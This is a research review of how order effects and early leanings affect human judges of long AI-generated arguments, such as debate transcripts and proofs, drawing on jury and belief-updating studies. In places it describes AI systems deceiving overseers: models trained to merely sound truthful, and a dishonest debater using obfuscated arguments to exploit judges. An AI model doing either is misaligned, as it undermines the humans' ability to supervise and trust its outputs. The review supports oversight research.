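# Early leanings and order effects in human judges of long AI-generated arguments

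## How people judge long AI arguments, and what an early leaning would do

An order effect is a difference in a person's final verdict caused only by the order in which they read the material. An early leaning is a provisional verdict formed before they finish reading. Psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly with short legal cases and everyday choices. They matter for AI because researchers have proposed supervising advanced AI systems by having people, called judges, read arguments that the systems write, such as debate transcripts and proofs with many steps, and decide which conclusion is right.

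Much of AI training already depends on such judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare candidate answers to a prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to score well with that predictor. The judges' errors therefore shape the model's behaviour. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) notes that people's preferences can follow an answer's length, its persuasiveness or its agreement with their own views. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the worst case, in which people cannot tell true outputs from false ones at all, so training produces models that merely sound truthful. The risk grows as the questions move beyond the judge's expertise. Scalable oversight is the search for methods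 that keep human judgments accurate on such questions.

### How an AI debate runs

AI debate is one of those methods. In the original version, from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

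"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge who asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge favors Bali again. The judge has changed sides twice in four short statements, each time for a good reason.

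Later experiments vary the format. A turn is one speech, and a round is a stage in which each debater speaks once. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes simultaneous turns, where both debaters see only the earlier rounds, from sequential turns, where the second speaker also sees the first speaker's turn in the same round. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used three rounds of simultaneous turns with 150 words per speech, so the judge read at most 900 words. Liu and colleagues used six turns about a detective story, in which each side describes the scene, accuses its suspect and then rebuts the other. Participants had to mark each turn as read before the next one appeared, and could give a verdict only after the last.

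The judge has a more active role in the study by Michael and colleagues. Before anyone argues, the judge states how probable each of two answers seems. The debaters, who have read a story that the judge has not, write their opening statements simultaneously. The judge, debater A and debater B then speak in rotation, and the judge gives a new probability each time. Continuing slightly lowers the judge's score, so the judge ends the debate when another round no longer seems worth the penalty.

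Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed this setup as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the judge cannot trust the expert and nobody contradicts it. When human debaters played the AI experts, the judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy. In separate sessions with GPT-4 as the expert, the researchers found no difference between the two procedures.

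These transcripts are all short compared with a research proof. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) limited each turn to 100 words to keep people's attention, so a whole debate was about 600 words. Applying such results to fifty-page arguments is extrapolation.

### The terms, with a small case

*Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) illustrates these terms with a theft case. Mock jurors judged whether Hans H. had stolen money from his company's safe. Few people knew the access code, a confident eyewitness placed him at the scene, and someone had seen his type of car there. But another witness saw him shortly after the theft in a place that was hard to reach in that time.

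A juror who has read only about the code and the eyewitness, and thinks "probably guilty", has an early leaning, whether or not they tell anyone. Halfway through the evidence, the experimenters asked some jurors which judgment they leaned towards and told them that the answer was not binding. Each answer was an interim judgment, which is an overall verdict or probability that a judge gives partway through. A step judgment concerns only one piece of the argument, such as whether line 12 of a proof follows from line 11. A judge can think line 12 is sound and still expect the proof to fail.

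Order effects include primacy, where earlier material counts for more, and recency, where later material does. In Solomon Asch's classic demonstration of primacy, described by the Bonn Institute, two groups read the same six traits of a person, one from "intelligent" down to "envious" and the other in reverse. The group that read "intelligent" first formed the more favourable impression. A juror who acquits a defendant when the alibi comes last but convicts him when it comes first shows recency. *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) describes primacy as adjusting too little to new information and recency as adjusting too much.

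They also compare two ways of collecting opinions. In a step-by-step response, the juror gives an updated probability of guilt after each piece of evidence. In an end-of-sequence response, the juror gives a probability only after a whole set of evidence. A step-by-step response is a series of interim judgments on the whole case, so it contains no step judgments.

Finally, a coherence shift is a change in how someone rates individual pieces of evidence, so that the ratings agree more with the verdict they favour. The juror who has come to believe Hans is guilty now finds the eyewitness more convincing than before and the alibi weaker.

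### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry about early leanings is that judges form a view early, interpret later steps to fit it, and reach a different verdict as a result. Each of these claims can be true without the ones that follow it.

A researcher can find out whether a leaning forms by asking judges during the reading. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo did this with mock jurors, who marked which party each piece of evidence favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards, and how sure they were that it would win in the end (American Psychological Association, *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict*, 2001). But asking may strengthen the leaning, or even create it. Asking only before and after the reading avoids this problem, but it can miss leanings that don't last. Carro and colleagues asked for a choice and a confidence rating at those two points, so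 they could not have seen a leaning that formed at the second turn and disappeared at the fifth.

A third option is to compare verdicts on part of the material with verdicts on all of it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges reached the same verdict from the opening statements alone as from the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions, depending on the models. This is good evidence that the openings usually determined the verdict, but it is no evidence of slanted reading, because the judges may have read the rebuttals fairly and found that they added little.

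Reinterpretation is harder to establish because the researcher needs both ratings of single items and an estimate of what those ratings would have been without a leaning. *Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) describes two approaches. Russo's group has people rate each item as it arrives and checks whether the current favourite predicts the next rating, often with a control group that rates the same items with no choice to make. Dan Simon's group has the same people rate the items before, during and after the decision. Engel and colleagues used the second approach. Their jurors first rated the clues in innocent settings (an eyewitness who is 99% sure of having seen someone bring flowers for a colleague) and rated the evidence against Hans only after giving a verdict. The ratings had moved towards the verdict by 4% to 5% of the scale. Because nothing was measured in between,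 the shift could have happened while jurors were reading or afterwards, as they justified a decision they had already made.

Perhaps the cleanest check that DeKay reports uses identical items for both options, such as two apartments that each have a tasteful, newly renovated interior. People still rated those items as favouring whichever apartment was ahead.

For the claim about verdicts, the researcher must assign people at random to different orders of the same material and compare where they end up. Even a clear result leaves the cause open. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, sort the explanations of primacy into four families, and only one of them is reinterpretation. Suppose judges of a debate side too often with whoever opened:

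- They may recall the opening arguments more easily when they decide.
- They may stop looking for more. In a third of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge had ended the session prematurely, after a single round or right after switching answers.
- They may understand the later arguments perfectly well and give them too little weight.
- They may read a sound rebuttal as a weak one.

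All four produce the same verdicts, and more than one may apply. Each would need a different remedy. For example, being able to reread a transcript would help a judge with a poor memory much more than one who misreads the rebuttal every time.

Reinterpreting evidence does not always produce a primacy effect. In the study by Engel and colleagues, jurors showed coherence shifts in every condition, yet their estimates of guilt showed a recency effect. The jurors made the evidence cohere around a view that the later items had helped to form.

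### What order should do: nothing

To call an order effect an error one needs a standard, and the usual one is Bayes' rule. MIT's *Bayesian Updating* (2014), a course reading, gives it in the form

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

The Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is right than if the other is. When the pieces of evidence are independent, the judge multiplies their ratios, so the order of the evidence does not affect the result.

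Suppose two answers, A and B, start at even odds. One item of evidence is four times as likely to appear if A is right as if B is right, another is three times as likely, and a third item is half as likely. The table gives two ideal readers' odds for A, with the probability in brackets.

| Order of the ratios | Start | After one item | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, ½ | 1:1 (50%) | 4:1 (80%) | 12:1 (92%) | 6:1 (86%) |
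| ½, 3, 4 | 1:1 (50%) | 1:2 (33%) | 3:2 (60%) | 6:1 (86%) |

After one item the two readers lean in opposite directions, and both are right to, so an early leaning is not in itself a mistake. It causes an error if it distorts the reader's judgment of the next ratio. If the second reader, who leans towards B at that point, judges the ratio of 3 to be 2, the final odds are 4:1, or 80% for A. The reader still picks A, so a study that recorded only the choice would miss the distortion. A reader who correctly judged the ratio to be 3 but gave the item about 63% of its weight would also finish at 80%, since 3 to the power 0.63 is about 2. Only a rating of the item itself could distinguish these two readers, and even that is hard in practice; DeKay notes that current models of the process do not clearly separate a changed evaluation from a changed weight.

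Items are independent here if, once we know which answer is right, knowing one item doesn't help us predict another. Two witnesses who compared notes are not independent. The first to speak may deserve a ratio of 4, and the second then adds almost nothing. The total is the same in either order, but how much each witness adds depends on who spoke first. So people may be right to rate an item differently because of what they have already read.

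Qiao and Lagnado calculated this standard separately for each participant. They asked how likely a piece of evidence was if the defendant was guilty and how likely if not, then combined the answers with that participant's previous estimate of guilt. If the participant's new estimate is close to the calculated one, the update agrees with their own ratings, but the ratings may still reflect a leaning because participants gave them with the earlier evidence in mind.

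### Debates and proofs are not lists of evidence

Experimenters can often reorder the parts of a mock trial, but they mostly can't reorder the turns of a debate, because many turns reply to earlier ones. For example, "Expedited passport service takes two weeks" is a decisive reply to an objection about the passport, but it seems irrelevant if it comes before the objection. When debaters write their turns simultaneously, experimenters can swap the two speeches within a round, because neither debater had seen the other's. Carro and colleagues did this, and Khan and colleagues showed AI judges each debate twice, with the debaters' order reversed the second time. When debaters speak sequentially, changing who goes first requires new speeches, so any difference in the verdict could come from the order, the content or both.

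The last speaker in a sequential debate also has a real advantage because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, the second debater can rebut the first one's final argument, but nobody can answer the second one's. (With AI judges, they found no significant difference between the two turn styles.) A judge who sides with the last speaker may be showing a recency effect, or may have noticed that the last point went unanswered. In the vacation example, the right answer depends on the final statement that still stands, so a judge who gave all four statements equal weight would be judging badly. The Bayesian standard still applies to the transcript as a whole, but it doesn't imply that the answer should stay the same if the turns are reordered.

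Proofs also differ from the list of evidence because strong steps can't make up for an invalid one. In the table above, a contrary item halved the odds, but the other two items more than made up for it. If step 40 of a 100-step proof does not follow and nobody can repair it, the proof fails however good the other 99 steps are, though the theorem may still be true for some other reason. Even if each step has an independent 99% chance of being valid, the chance that all 100 are valid is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%, so a reader who finds every step "almost certainly fine" has little reason to be confident in the whole proof.

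If an early leaning makes a judge read one item of weighted evidence slightly too generously, the judge's probability moves a little. In a proof, the same generosity at the one bad step turns a rejection into an acceptance. Early material can also decide the verdict on a proof without any bias, since a checker who finds a fatal error at step 3 can correctly reject the proof without reading the rest.

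Irving and colleagues hoped that debate could take advantage of this structure. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some large number. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent Bob says which. They keep splitting the disputed half in the same way until one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about twenty splits. The judge does some addition and subtraction and makes one step judgment at the end, so any general impression of Alice's case is irrelevant.

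It is less certain that real arguments can be divided this neatly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified in 2020. In this problem, a debater on the wrong side builds a chain of argument so long and complicated that the honest opponent has no simple, concise rebuttal. The judge then has no single step to test and must rely on an overall impression of the chain, which is where an early leaning can have the most influence.

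## Theories of when the order of evidence changes a verdict

Psychologists explain order effects in two main ways. Some hold that judges adjust their degree of belief after each item of evidence. Others hold that judges try to fit all the items into one coherent story, so the conclusion they currently favour affects how they interpret each item. Either process can produce primacy or recency, but the two theories make different predictions about how judges' thinking develops before the verdict.

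### Adjusting a running belief

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model in 1992, and researchers still use it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), for example, cites it as background for an experiment on how people revise their beliefs while working with an AI system. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, restate its central equation:

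C_k = C_(k−1) + w_k × (s(e_k) − R)

C_k is the judge's belief in a claim after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge would give the item a strength of s(e_k) if it stood alone. R is the reference point the judge compares that strength with, and w_k is a weight between 0 and 1.

When the question is whether a claim is true, R is 0 and strengths run from −1 (as strongly against as possible) to +1. The weight then depends on the current belief:

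- For an opposing item, w_k = α × C_(k−1).
- For a supporting item, w_k = β × (1 − C_(k−1)).

Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000), in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, describe α and β as a person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. They criticize the model, fairly, for attributing differences in sensitivity to personality without identifying what causes them. Barnett and colleagues set both α and β to 1 in their version, which is full sensitivity.

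Opposing evidence lowers a judge's belief in proportion to how strong that belief already is, and supporting evidence raises it in proportion to how far it is from certainty. The same objection therefore lowers a confident judge's belief more than a doubtful judge's. Psychologists call this a contrast effect.

Suppose a judge starts at 0.5, with full sensitivity, and reads one item of strength +0.6 and one of −0.6.

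| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting item first | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Opposing item first | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The judge sides with whichever item came last, even though the evidence is perfectly balanced. The difference in final belief between the two orders is α × β × the product of the two strengths (here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), whatever the starting belief. So the equation gives a recency effect for any such pair of conflicting items, but a large one only when both items are strong.

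If every item supports the claim, order makes no difference. Each item multiplies the remaining doubt, 1 − C, by a fixed factor, and the product is the same in any sequence.

Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, tested the prediction for conflicting items. Forty students played a naval captain deciding whether an approaching plane was friendly, based on two clues, the plane's route and its reply to a radio warning. They first practised with feedback on 50 planes, in which those with one good clue and one bad clue were friendly exactly half the time. Afterwards, they still rated such a plane as friendlier when the good clue came second.

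### Adding and averaging

Hogarth and Einhorn distinguish two ways of encoding an item. In evaluation, the judge treats it as a point for or against a claim, as in the example above. In estimation, the judge treats it as a reading on a scale, like one more review of a restaurant, and compares it with the current belief. R is then C_(k−1) instead of 0. With a constant weight w, which is a simplification, the equation becomes a moving average:

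C_k = (1 − w) × C_(k−1) + w × s(e_k)

A judge who averages can lose confidence after reading favourable evidence. If the belief is 0.9, the weight w is 0.5 and the next item is worth 0.7, the belief drops to 0.8, whereas a judge who adds would have become more confident.

Averaging also produces recency, but the gap between the two orders is now w² times the difference in value between the items, whether or not they favour the same side. This helps to explain a result from Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*. They found recency with conflicting evidence, as the model predicts, even after training people to assess the items. But the size of the effect depended mainly on how far apart the two items were in value, whether or not they conflicted, while the adding version predicts no order effect for items on the same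 side. People may average even when the experimenter has asked a question that calls for adding, although Barnett and colleagues found that adding fitted their own data better.

The difference between averaging and adding would matter in a long argument, which usually mixes strong and weak points for the same conclusion. If a proof or speech ended on a weak supporting point, a judge who averages would become less convinced, while a judge who adds would become slightly more convinced.

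Judges can also have a sensible reason to doubt a claim more after seeing weak support for it, which is that stronger support may not exist. Barnett and colleagues told participants that two contestants could see the same five sticks and that each could show one to a judge. One contestant would be rewarded for convincing the judge that the sticks' average length was more than five inches, and the other for convincing the judge that it was less. A six-inch stick from the "longer" side is literally evidence for "longer", but if it was the best that contestant could show, the remaining sticks were probably short. About two thirds of the 723 participants expected a contestant to lead with the best stick available, and in this group weak evidence backfired. Their average rating fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral, while the other participants' average stayed at 50.1.

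This set-up resembles an AI debate more closely than most basic experiments, since two opposed advocates choose what to show and the judge knows their incentives. The judges gave a rating after each stick, and their ratings showed a recency effect. When the two sticks were equally strong, judges ended up leaning towards whoever had shown the second one. However, the judges saw only two sticks, and neither contestant could reply to the other.

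### Response mode, complexity and length

The model's predictions for conflicting evidence depend on when the judge answers and what the material is like.

| Material | Judge answers after every item | Judge answers only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series, simple or complex | Push towards primacy | Push towards primacy |

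Primacy appears in the top right cell because a judge who doesn't have to answer until the end can use the early material as an anchor and then make a single adjustment for everything else. In a made-up case, a judge starts at 0.5 and reads three items of +0.6 followed by three of −0.6. A judge who adjusts after every item ends at 0.06, or at 0.94 if the order is reversed, which is a recency effect. If the first item instead sets the anchor at 0.8 and the judge makes one adjustment for the average of the other five, which is −0.12, the same equation gives 0.70, or 0.30 in the reverse order, which is a primacy effect.

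Complex material is supposed to remove that primacy. As Qiao and Lagnado explain the argument, combining many complicated items at the end puts a heavy load on memory. People therefore fall back on what they remember best, usually the latest item, and in effect update as they go even though nobody has asked them to. The experimenter controls when the judge answers, but not when the judge makes up their mind. (Qiao and Lagnado's own mock jurors showed no order effect when they answered after whole sets of evidence, which counts against this part of the model.)

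Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to become less sensitive to new items over a long series, which they took to mean roughly 17 items or more. This works against the contrast effect. In the two-item example, if the judge's sensitivity to the second item falls to a fraction f of its full value, the final belief is 0.8 − 0.48f with the supporting item first and 0.2 + 0.48f with the opposing item first. The two are equal when f is 0.625. The last item has more influence when f is above that value, and the first item has more when f is below it. At f = 0.3, for instance, the judge ends at 0.66 if the supporting item came first and 0.34 if the opposing item did.

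For long, complex material, which is what AI systems produce, the model therefore suggests only a tendency towards primacy, because its equation doesn't specify how fast sensitivity fades. It's also unclear what should count as an item. A debate with six 100-word turns is a short series of complex items if the judge weighs each turn as a whole, in which case the model predicts recency, but it is a long series if the judge weighs each sentence separately. Even a 200-step proof may be a shorter series than it looks, because a mathematician may take in a page at a time as "the standard part".

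The equation also fits proofs badly, because it lets a later sound step make up for a fatal error. With full sensitivity, an error of the maximum opposing strength, −1, drops the belief to 0, as it should, but a sound next step worth +0.6 then raises it to 0.6. The equation cannot distinguish a repair of the error from an unrelated sound step. The belief-adjustment experiments don't show whether real readers of proofs regain confidence in this way.

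### Tests with longer sequences of signals

The right answer is hard to determine in court cases and naval exercises, so some researchers use urns instead. The participant knows that a hidden urn contains mostly one colour or mostly the other, sees draws from it one at a time, and states a probability. Every draw has a known Bayes factor, so any order effect is an error.

In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, the sequences were eight beads long. The researchers started from Bayes' rule in its log-odds form. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying odds becomes adding log-odds. They then gave each part a weight:

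new log-odds = ω₁ × old log-odds + ω₂ × log of the Bayes factor

If ω₁ is 1, order has no effect, even when ω₂ is wrong and the person over- or underrates every bead. If ω₁ is below 1, some of the old belief leaks away at every update, so later beads count for more. People in the two online studies did give more weight to recent beads. Recency can therefore come from a leak alone, without any contrast effect, and small leaks add up. With ω₁ at 0.9, the first of eight beads has 48% of the weight of the last. Extrapolated to 100 steps, the formula gives the first step almost no weight, but nobody in these studies saw that many items, and a judge with a transcript can look back.

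Averages can also hide large differences between people. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, showed each participant several sequences of four signals, three pointing one way and one the other. The conflicting signal came second, third or last. Only a quarter to a third of participants gave answers that depended on the order. When the conflicting signal came last, these participants' final belief in the side with more signals was 25 to 57 percentage points lower than when it came earlier, and they often switched to the wrong side despite the three-to-one evidence. Whether the conflicting signal came second or third made almost no difference.

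If judges of AI arguments are similar, a modest average recency effect might come from a few people whose verdicts the last speaker can reverse, while the rest are unaffected. In that case, it would be a mistake to give every judge the same correction.

Sarnoff's other main result is a problem for the belief-adjustment model. In the equation, C_(k−1) stands for everything the judge has read so far, so two judges at 0.7 should react identically to the same new item, whatever evidence brought them there. Sarnoff tested this by giving the same people two kinds of task. In one they built up a belief from successive signals, and in the other the experimenter told them the starting probability. Even participants whose answers did not depend on order reacted differently in the two tasks. When they had built up the belief themselves, they moved more on a signal that agreed with it and less on one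 that conflicted, and their final beliefs were up to 15 points more extreme. Their beliefs also rose by 4 to 10 points as further signals accumulated, even when those signals cancelled out. People seem to respond to the whole collection of signals and not just to their latest probability estimate.

Two judges who state the same probability can therefore differ in how easily later arguments change their minds. A judge who says 70% after reading half a debate may be harder to sway than one who has read a summary and been told to start at 70%.

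The evidence conflicts on whether practice removes order effects. Wang and colleagues gave 140 students four blocks of 36 practice trials on the naval task. Before training, the students' average belief that a plane with mixed clues was friendly was 41.9 out of 100 when the good clue came first and 50.8 when it came last. By the third block, the difference had disappeared. But *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) describes three experiments with a very similar task in which order effects persisted after practice. The improvement in Wang and colleagues' study also depended on feedback after each training trial, which judges can't get on questions that nobody can yet answer.

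### Fitting the evidence into a story

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie argued that jurors build a narrative that links the evidence by cause and effect, instead of keeping a running total. In this story model, jurors then look for the verdict that best fits the narrative. Engel and colleagues list what makes a story acceptable: it covers most of the evidence, it is coherent, and no rival story does as well.

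On this view, which side presents its evidence first should hardly matter, because the juror fits all of it together at the end. The arrangement of the evidence can still matter if it helps the juror build a story. Qiao and Lagnado report that Pennington and Hastie found that evidence arranged as the events unfolded influenced jurors differently from the same evidence sorted by legal issue. A debater who tells the judge what happened, in order, might then have an advantage over one who answers point by point, regardless of who goes first.

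Constraint-satisfaction networks are a computational version of this idea, in which each item of evidence and each possible conclusion is a node. Compatible nodes raise each other's activation, incompatible nodes lower it, and the program repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. The theory attributes coherence shifts to the links running in both directions. A conclusion that gets slightly ahead raises the activation of the evidence for it and lowers that of the evidence against it, which widens its lead.

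A network that receives all the evidence at once has no order effects. Wang and colleagues point out that Echo, Paul Thagard's network model of this kind, could not handle evidence that arrives in sequence, and they built an extended version, UEcho, that can. So to predict primacy or recency from the drive for coherence, a theorist also has to say when the reader settles on a story.

A reader who settles on an answer early shows primacy. In a made-up example, four items have log-odds of +1, +1, −1 and −1, with positive values favouring answer A and negative values favouring answer B. A fair reader ends at 0, or 50%. A second reader, from the second item on, shifts each item's log-odds by 0.3 towards whichever answer is ahead.

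| Item | True log-odds | Log-odds as read | Running total | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 73% |
| 2 | +1 | +1.3 | +2.3 | 91% |
| 3 | −1 | −0.7 | +1.6 | 83% |
| 4 | −1 | −0.7 | +0.9 | 71% |

In the reverse order the total is −0.9, and A ends at 29%. The reader moved in the right direction at every step but still ended up with a clear preference, even though the evidence was balanced.

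Alternating the sides, as a debate does, doesn't help. In the order +1, −1, +1, −1, answer A stays ahead throughout and the total is again +0.9. Each further pair of balanced items adds 0.6, so after 20 items the total would be +5.7, or more than 99% for A. A real reader probably wouldn't distort every item by the same amount for that long, but the example shows how a slant too small to notice in any single rating could decide a long debate.

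Simulations in *Serial-position effects in preference construction* (Canic and Pachur, 2014) suggest that length has the opposite effect. The simulated person sees a series of options and compares each one with the current favourite, with some tendency to keep the favourite. Sizeable primacy appeared only when the series was fairly short or the tendency was strong, presumably because an early favourite in a long series faces many comparisons and is dropped as soon as it loses one. A debate between two fixed answers is closer to the toy calculation, in that evidence for the leading answer accumulates. But in a long proof, any step might fail, so an early good impression has many chances to be overturned.

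Coherence can produce a recency effect if the late evidence is strong enough to change the story. Suppose two items of +1 come before one of −3. The slanted reader discounts the last item to −2.7, but the total still falls from +2.3 to −0.4, and the reader now favors B. If the reader then reconsiders the first two items, they will look weaker than before. Engel and colleagues add that the reader is attending to the latest evidence, which may give it extra influence while the story is still forming.

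Leonard Adelman reports in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* that experienced Patriot air-defence officers in a simulator interpreted the same information differently when it arrived in a different order. They showed primacy when they could explain away the most recent item and recency when they couldn't. For debates and proofs, whether a judge can explain away the latest item seems a more useful guide to order effects than the number of items. A judge can explain away a vague objection ("this step may not hold in general") much more easily than a specific counterexample.

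Reinterpretation accompanied recency in Engel and colleagues' mock trial, and two theoretical works suggest how that can happen. *Sequential information processing in persuasion* proposes that people interpret later information as closer to their first impression when the two are fairly similar, but as further from it when the two plainly contradict each other. A rebuttal that flatly contradicts a strong opening could then seem more damaging than it is. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) builds confirmation bias into a mathematical model of persuasion and finds that the model predicts recency. Primacy appears only under a "boomerang" setting, in which an attempt at persuasion moves a person's opinion further from the position being argued.

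### Observations that would separate the accounts

Every account can produce both kinds of order effect, so an experimenter has to look at single items to tell the accounts apart. A neutral item, which favours neither answer, is especially informative when presented after the judge has formed a leaning. The table is for a judge whose belief in A is 0.8 and uses the weights and shifts from the earlier examples.

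| Observation | Adding | Averaging | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in A after a neutral item | Stays at 0.80 | Falls to 0.65 | Rises to 0.84 |
| Effect of an objection when the leaning is strong | Larger than usual | Larger than usual | Smaller, if the judge can explain it away |
| Second rating of an early item, after the lead has changed | Same as before | Same as before | Moves towards the new leader |

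The experimenter should measure the effect of an objection in odds, because the same change in probability represents a different amount of evidence near the middle of the scale than near the ends. In the adding model, an item of −0.6 takes a favourable judge from 0.9 to 0.36, dividing the odds by 16, but takes a doubtful judge from 0.3 to 0.12, dividing them by only about 3. In the coherence calculation, a lean towards A instead weakens the objection, which divides the odds by 2.0 when it ought to divide them by 2.7.

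The third observation is perhaps the most informative. In the belief-adjustment model, a judge updates on each item once and never re-evaluates it. If judges go back and mark down the opening argument after a strong rebuttal, without having learned anything that bears on that argument, the model's equation alone can't explain the change.

Some existing results fit the coherence account and others fit a contrast effect, and the kind of material may be part of the reason. The slanted ratings in DeKay's apartment example fit the coherence account. In Sarnoff's study, the minority whose judgments depended on order overreacted to conflicting signals, which fits a contrast effect. But a coloured ball from an urn with known proportions leaves almost nothing to interpret, unlike a paragraph of legal reasoning or a terse step in a proof, so urn experiments probably understate how much a leaning can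 change the reading of an argument.

Running these tests on AI arguments would take some care. Asking judges what they believe can change their belief, an effect some theorists have modelled with the mathematics of quantum probability. A neutral remark from a debater can also influence judges because, as the stick contest showed, they may reasonably conclude that the debater has no useful evidence. In a debate, the experimenter would do better to insert a background fact from a source with no stake in the outcome.

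A simpler version of this test uses a proof. The experimenter could insert a line that is correct but adds nothing to the proof, such as a restated definition, once after a persuasive opening and once after a doubtful one, and ask readers each time how likely the proof is to be right. If the line raises their confidence in the first case and lowers it in the second, they are interpreting it according to what they already believe.

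## Mock-jury experiments on evidence order and early leanings

*Coherence-based reasoning and order effects in legal judgments* (Engel, Timme and Glöckner, 2020; first circulated as a preprint in 2017) reports the closest existing test of whether an early leaning survives to the verdict. The researchers gave mock jurors a theft case and independently varied the order of the evidence and whether jurors had to state a leaning halfway through.

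### One theft case in three orders

In the first of their two studies, 221 people, mostly in their early twenties, judged Hans H. online. Some read the five incriminating items first and the exonerating ones afterwards. The others read them in a balanced order, with the two kinds roughly alternating. Each item appeared once, with a sentence or two of argument from the lawyers, and jurors could not go back to it. Jurors were told to convict only if they had no reasonable doubt.

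Jurors who read the incriminating evidence first ended up thinking Hans less likely to be guilty than jurors who read the evidence in a balanced order. The gap was about 12 percentage points among jurors who hadn't stated a leaning. Verdicts differed in the same direction, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.21).

The first study's result might have come from something unusual about the balanced order, because it compared only two orders. So the second study, with 332 people, added an order that put the exonerating evidence first.

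| Second study | Incriminating first | Balanced | Exonerating first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaned towards guilty at the midpoint | 60.5% | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Convicted at the end, after stating a leaning | 32.6% | 45.0% | 57.6% |
| Average final probability of guilt, after stating a leaning | 53.3% | 59.5% | 64.1% |
| Convicted at the end, no leaning requested | 28% | 41% | 55% |
| Average final probability of guilt, no leaning requested | 54.0% | 64.5% | 68.7% |

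(The last two rows come from adding up the coefficients in the regressions that Engel and colleagues report.)

The first row shows a recency effect, in the opposite direction to all the other rows. About one in eight of the jurors who began with the exonerating evidence leaned towards guilty at the midpoint, but more than half convicted. Six in ten of those who began with the incriminating evidence leaned towards guilty at the midpoint, but only a third convicted. The difference between the two extreme orders is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002 for both verdicts and probabilities).

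A leaning towards "not guilty" is weak evidence that a juror thinks Hans is innocent, because a juror who thinks he is 70% likely to be the thief has a reasonable doubt and should lean towards acquittal. That may be why four in ten jurors leaned that way after reading only incriminating evidence. The judge of an AI debate picks the more likely answer, so asking judges which way they lean would detect weaker leanings in a debate than in a criminal case.

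The jurors also underestimated the probability of guilt, and this error was larger than the effect of order. The calculated probability was above 99.9% in the version of the case used for the first study, and the second study changed only minor facts. Every group's average was at least 30 points too low, whereas the largest gap between orders was about 15 points. The jurors who read the exonerating evidence first came closest to the calculated probability, presumably because the incriminating evidence was fresh in their minds.

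### Whether stating a leaning mattered

Engel and colleagues thought that stating a leaning might give early evidence more influence, producing a primacy effect. They found no significant sign of this and concluded that legal systems need not worry about judges or jurors who assess a case provisionally.

The data are too imprecise to be that reassuring. In the second study, the final probabilities in the two extreme orders were 14.7 points apart among jurors who had stated no leaning and 10.8 points apart among those who had. The recency effect was therefore about 4 points smaller after a stated leaning, in the direction the primacy hypothesis predicts. But the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval that runs from a reduction of about 18 points to an increase of about 10. Stating a leaning could have eliminated the recency effect or made it two thirds larger, and this study might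 well have failed to detect either change. The estimate and its uncertainty are almost the same in the first study.

Jurors in the comparison group never saw the leaning question, but they read the same one-sided evidence, and most of them probably had a view by the midpoint. The experiment therefore compares stated leanings with unstated ones, and it can't show what would happen to a juror who had no leaning at all.

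### Correction, or just hearing the other side?

Engel and colleagues argue that the reversal between leaning and verdict occurs because jurors correct for their early bias. They base this on a statistical model of the jurors who stated a leaning, which predicts each juror's final probability from the leaning and the order of the evidence.

Among jurors who read the same order, those who had leaned towards guilty gave final probabilities about 24 points higher than those who had not. Jurors in the exonerating-first order were 48.6 percentage points less likely to lean towards guilty than jurors in the incriminating-first order. If order affected final probabilities only through these leanings, the exonerating-first group's would have been about 12 points lower (0.242 × 48.6). They were about 11 points higher. The model's estimate of the direct effect of order is therefore 22.5 points, which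 Engel and colleagues call the correction.

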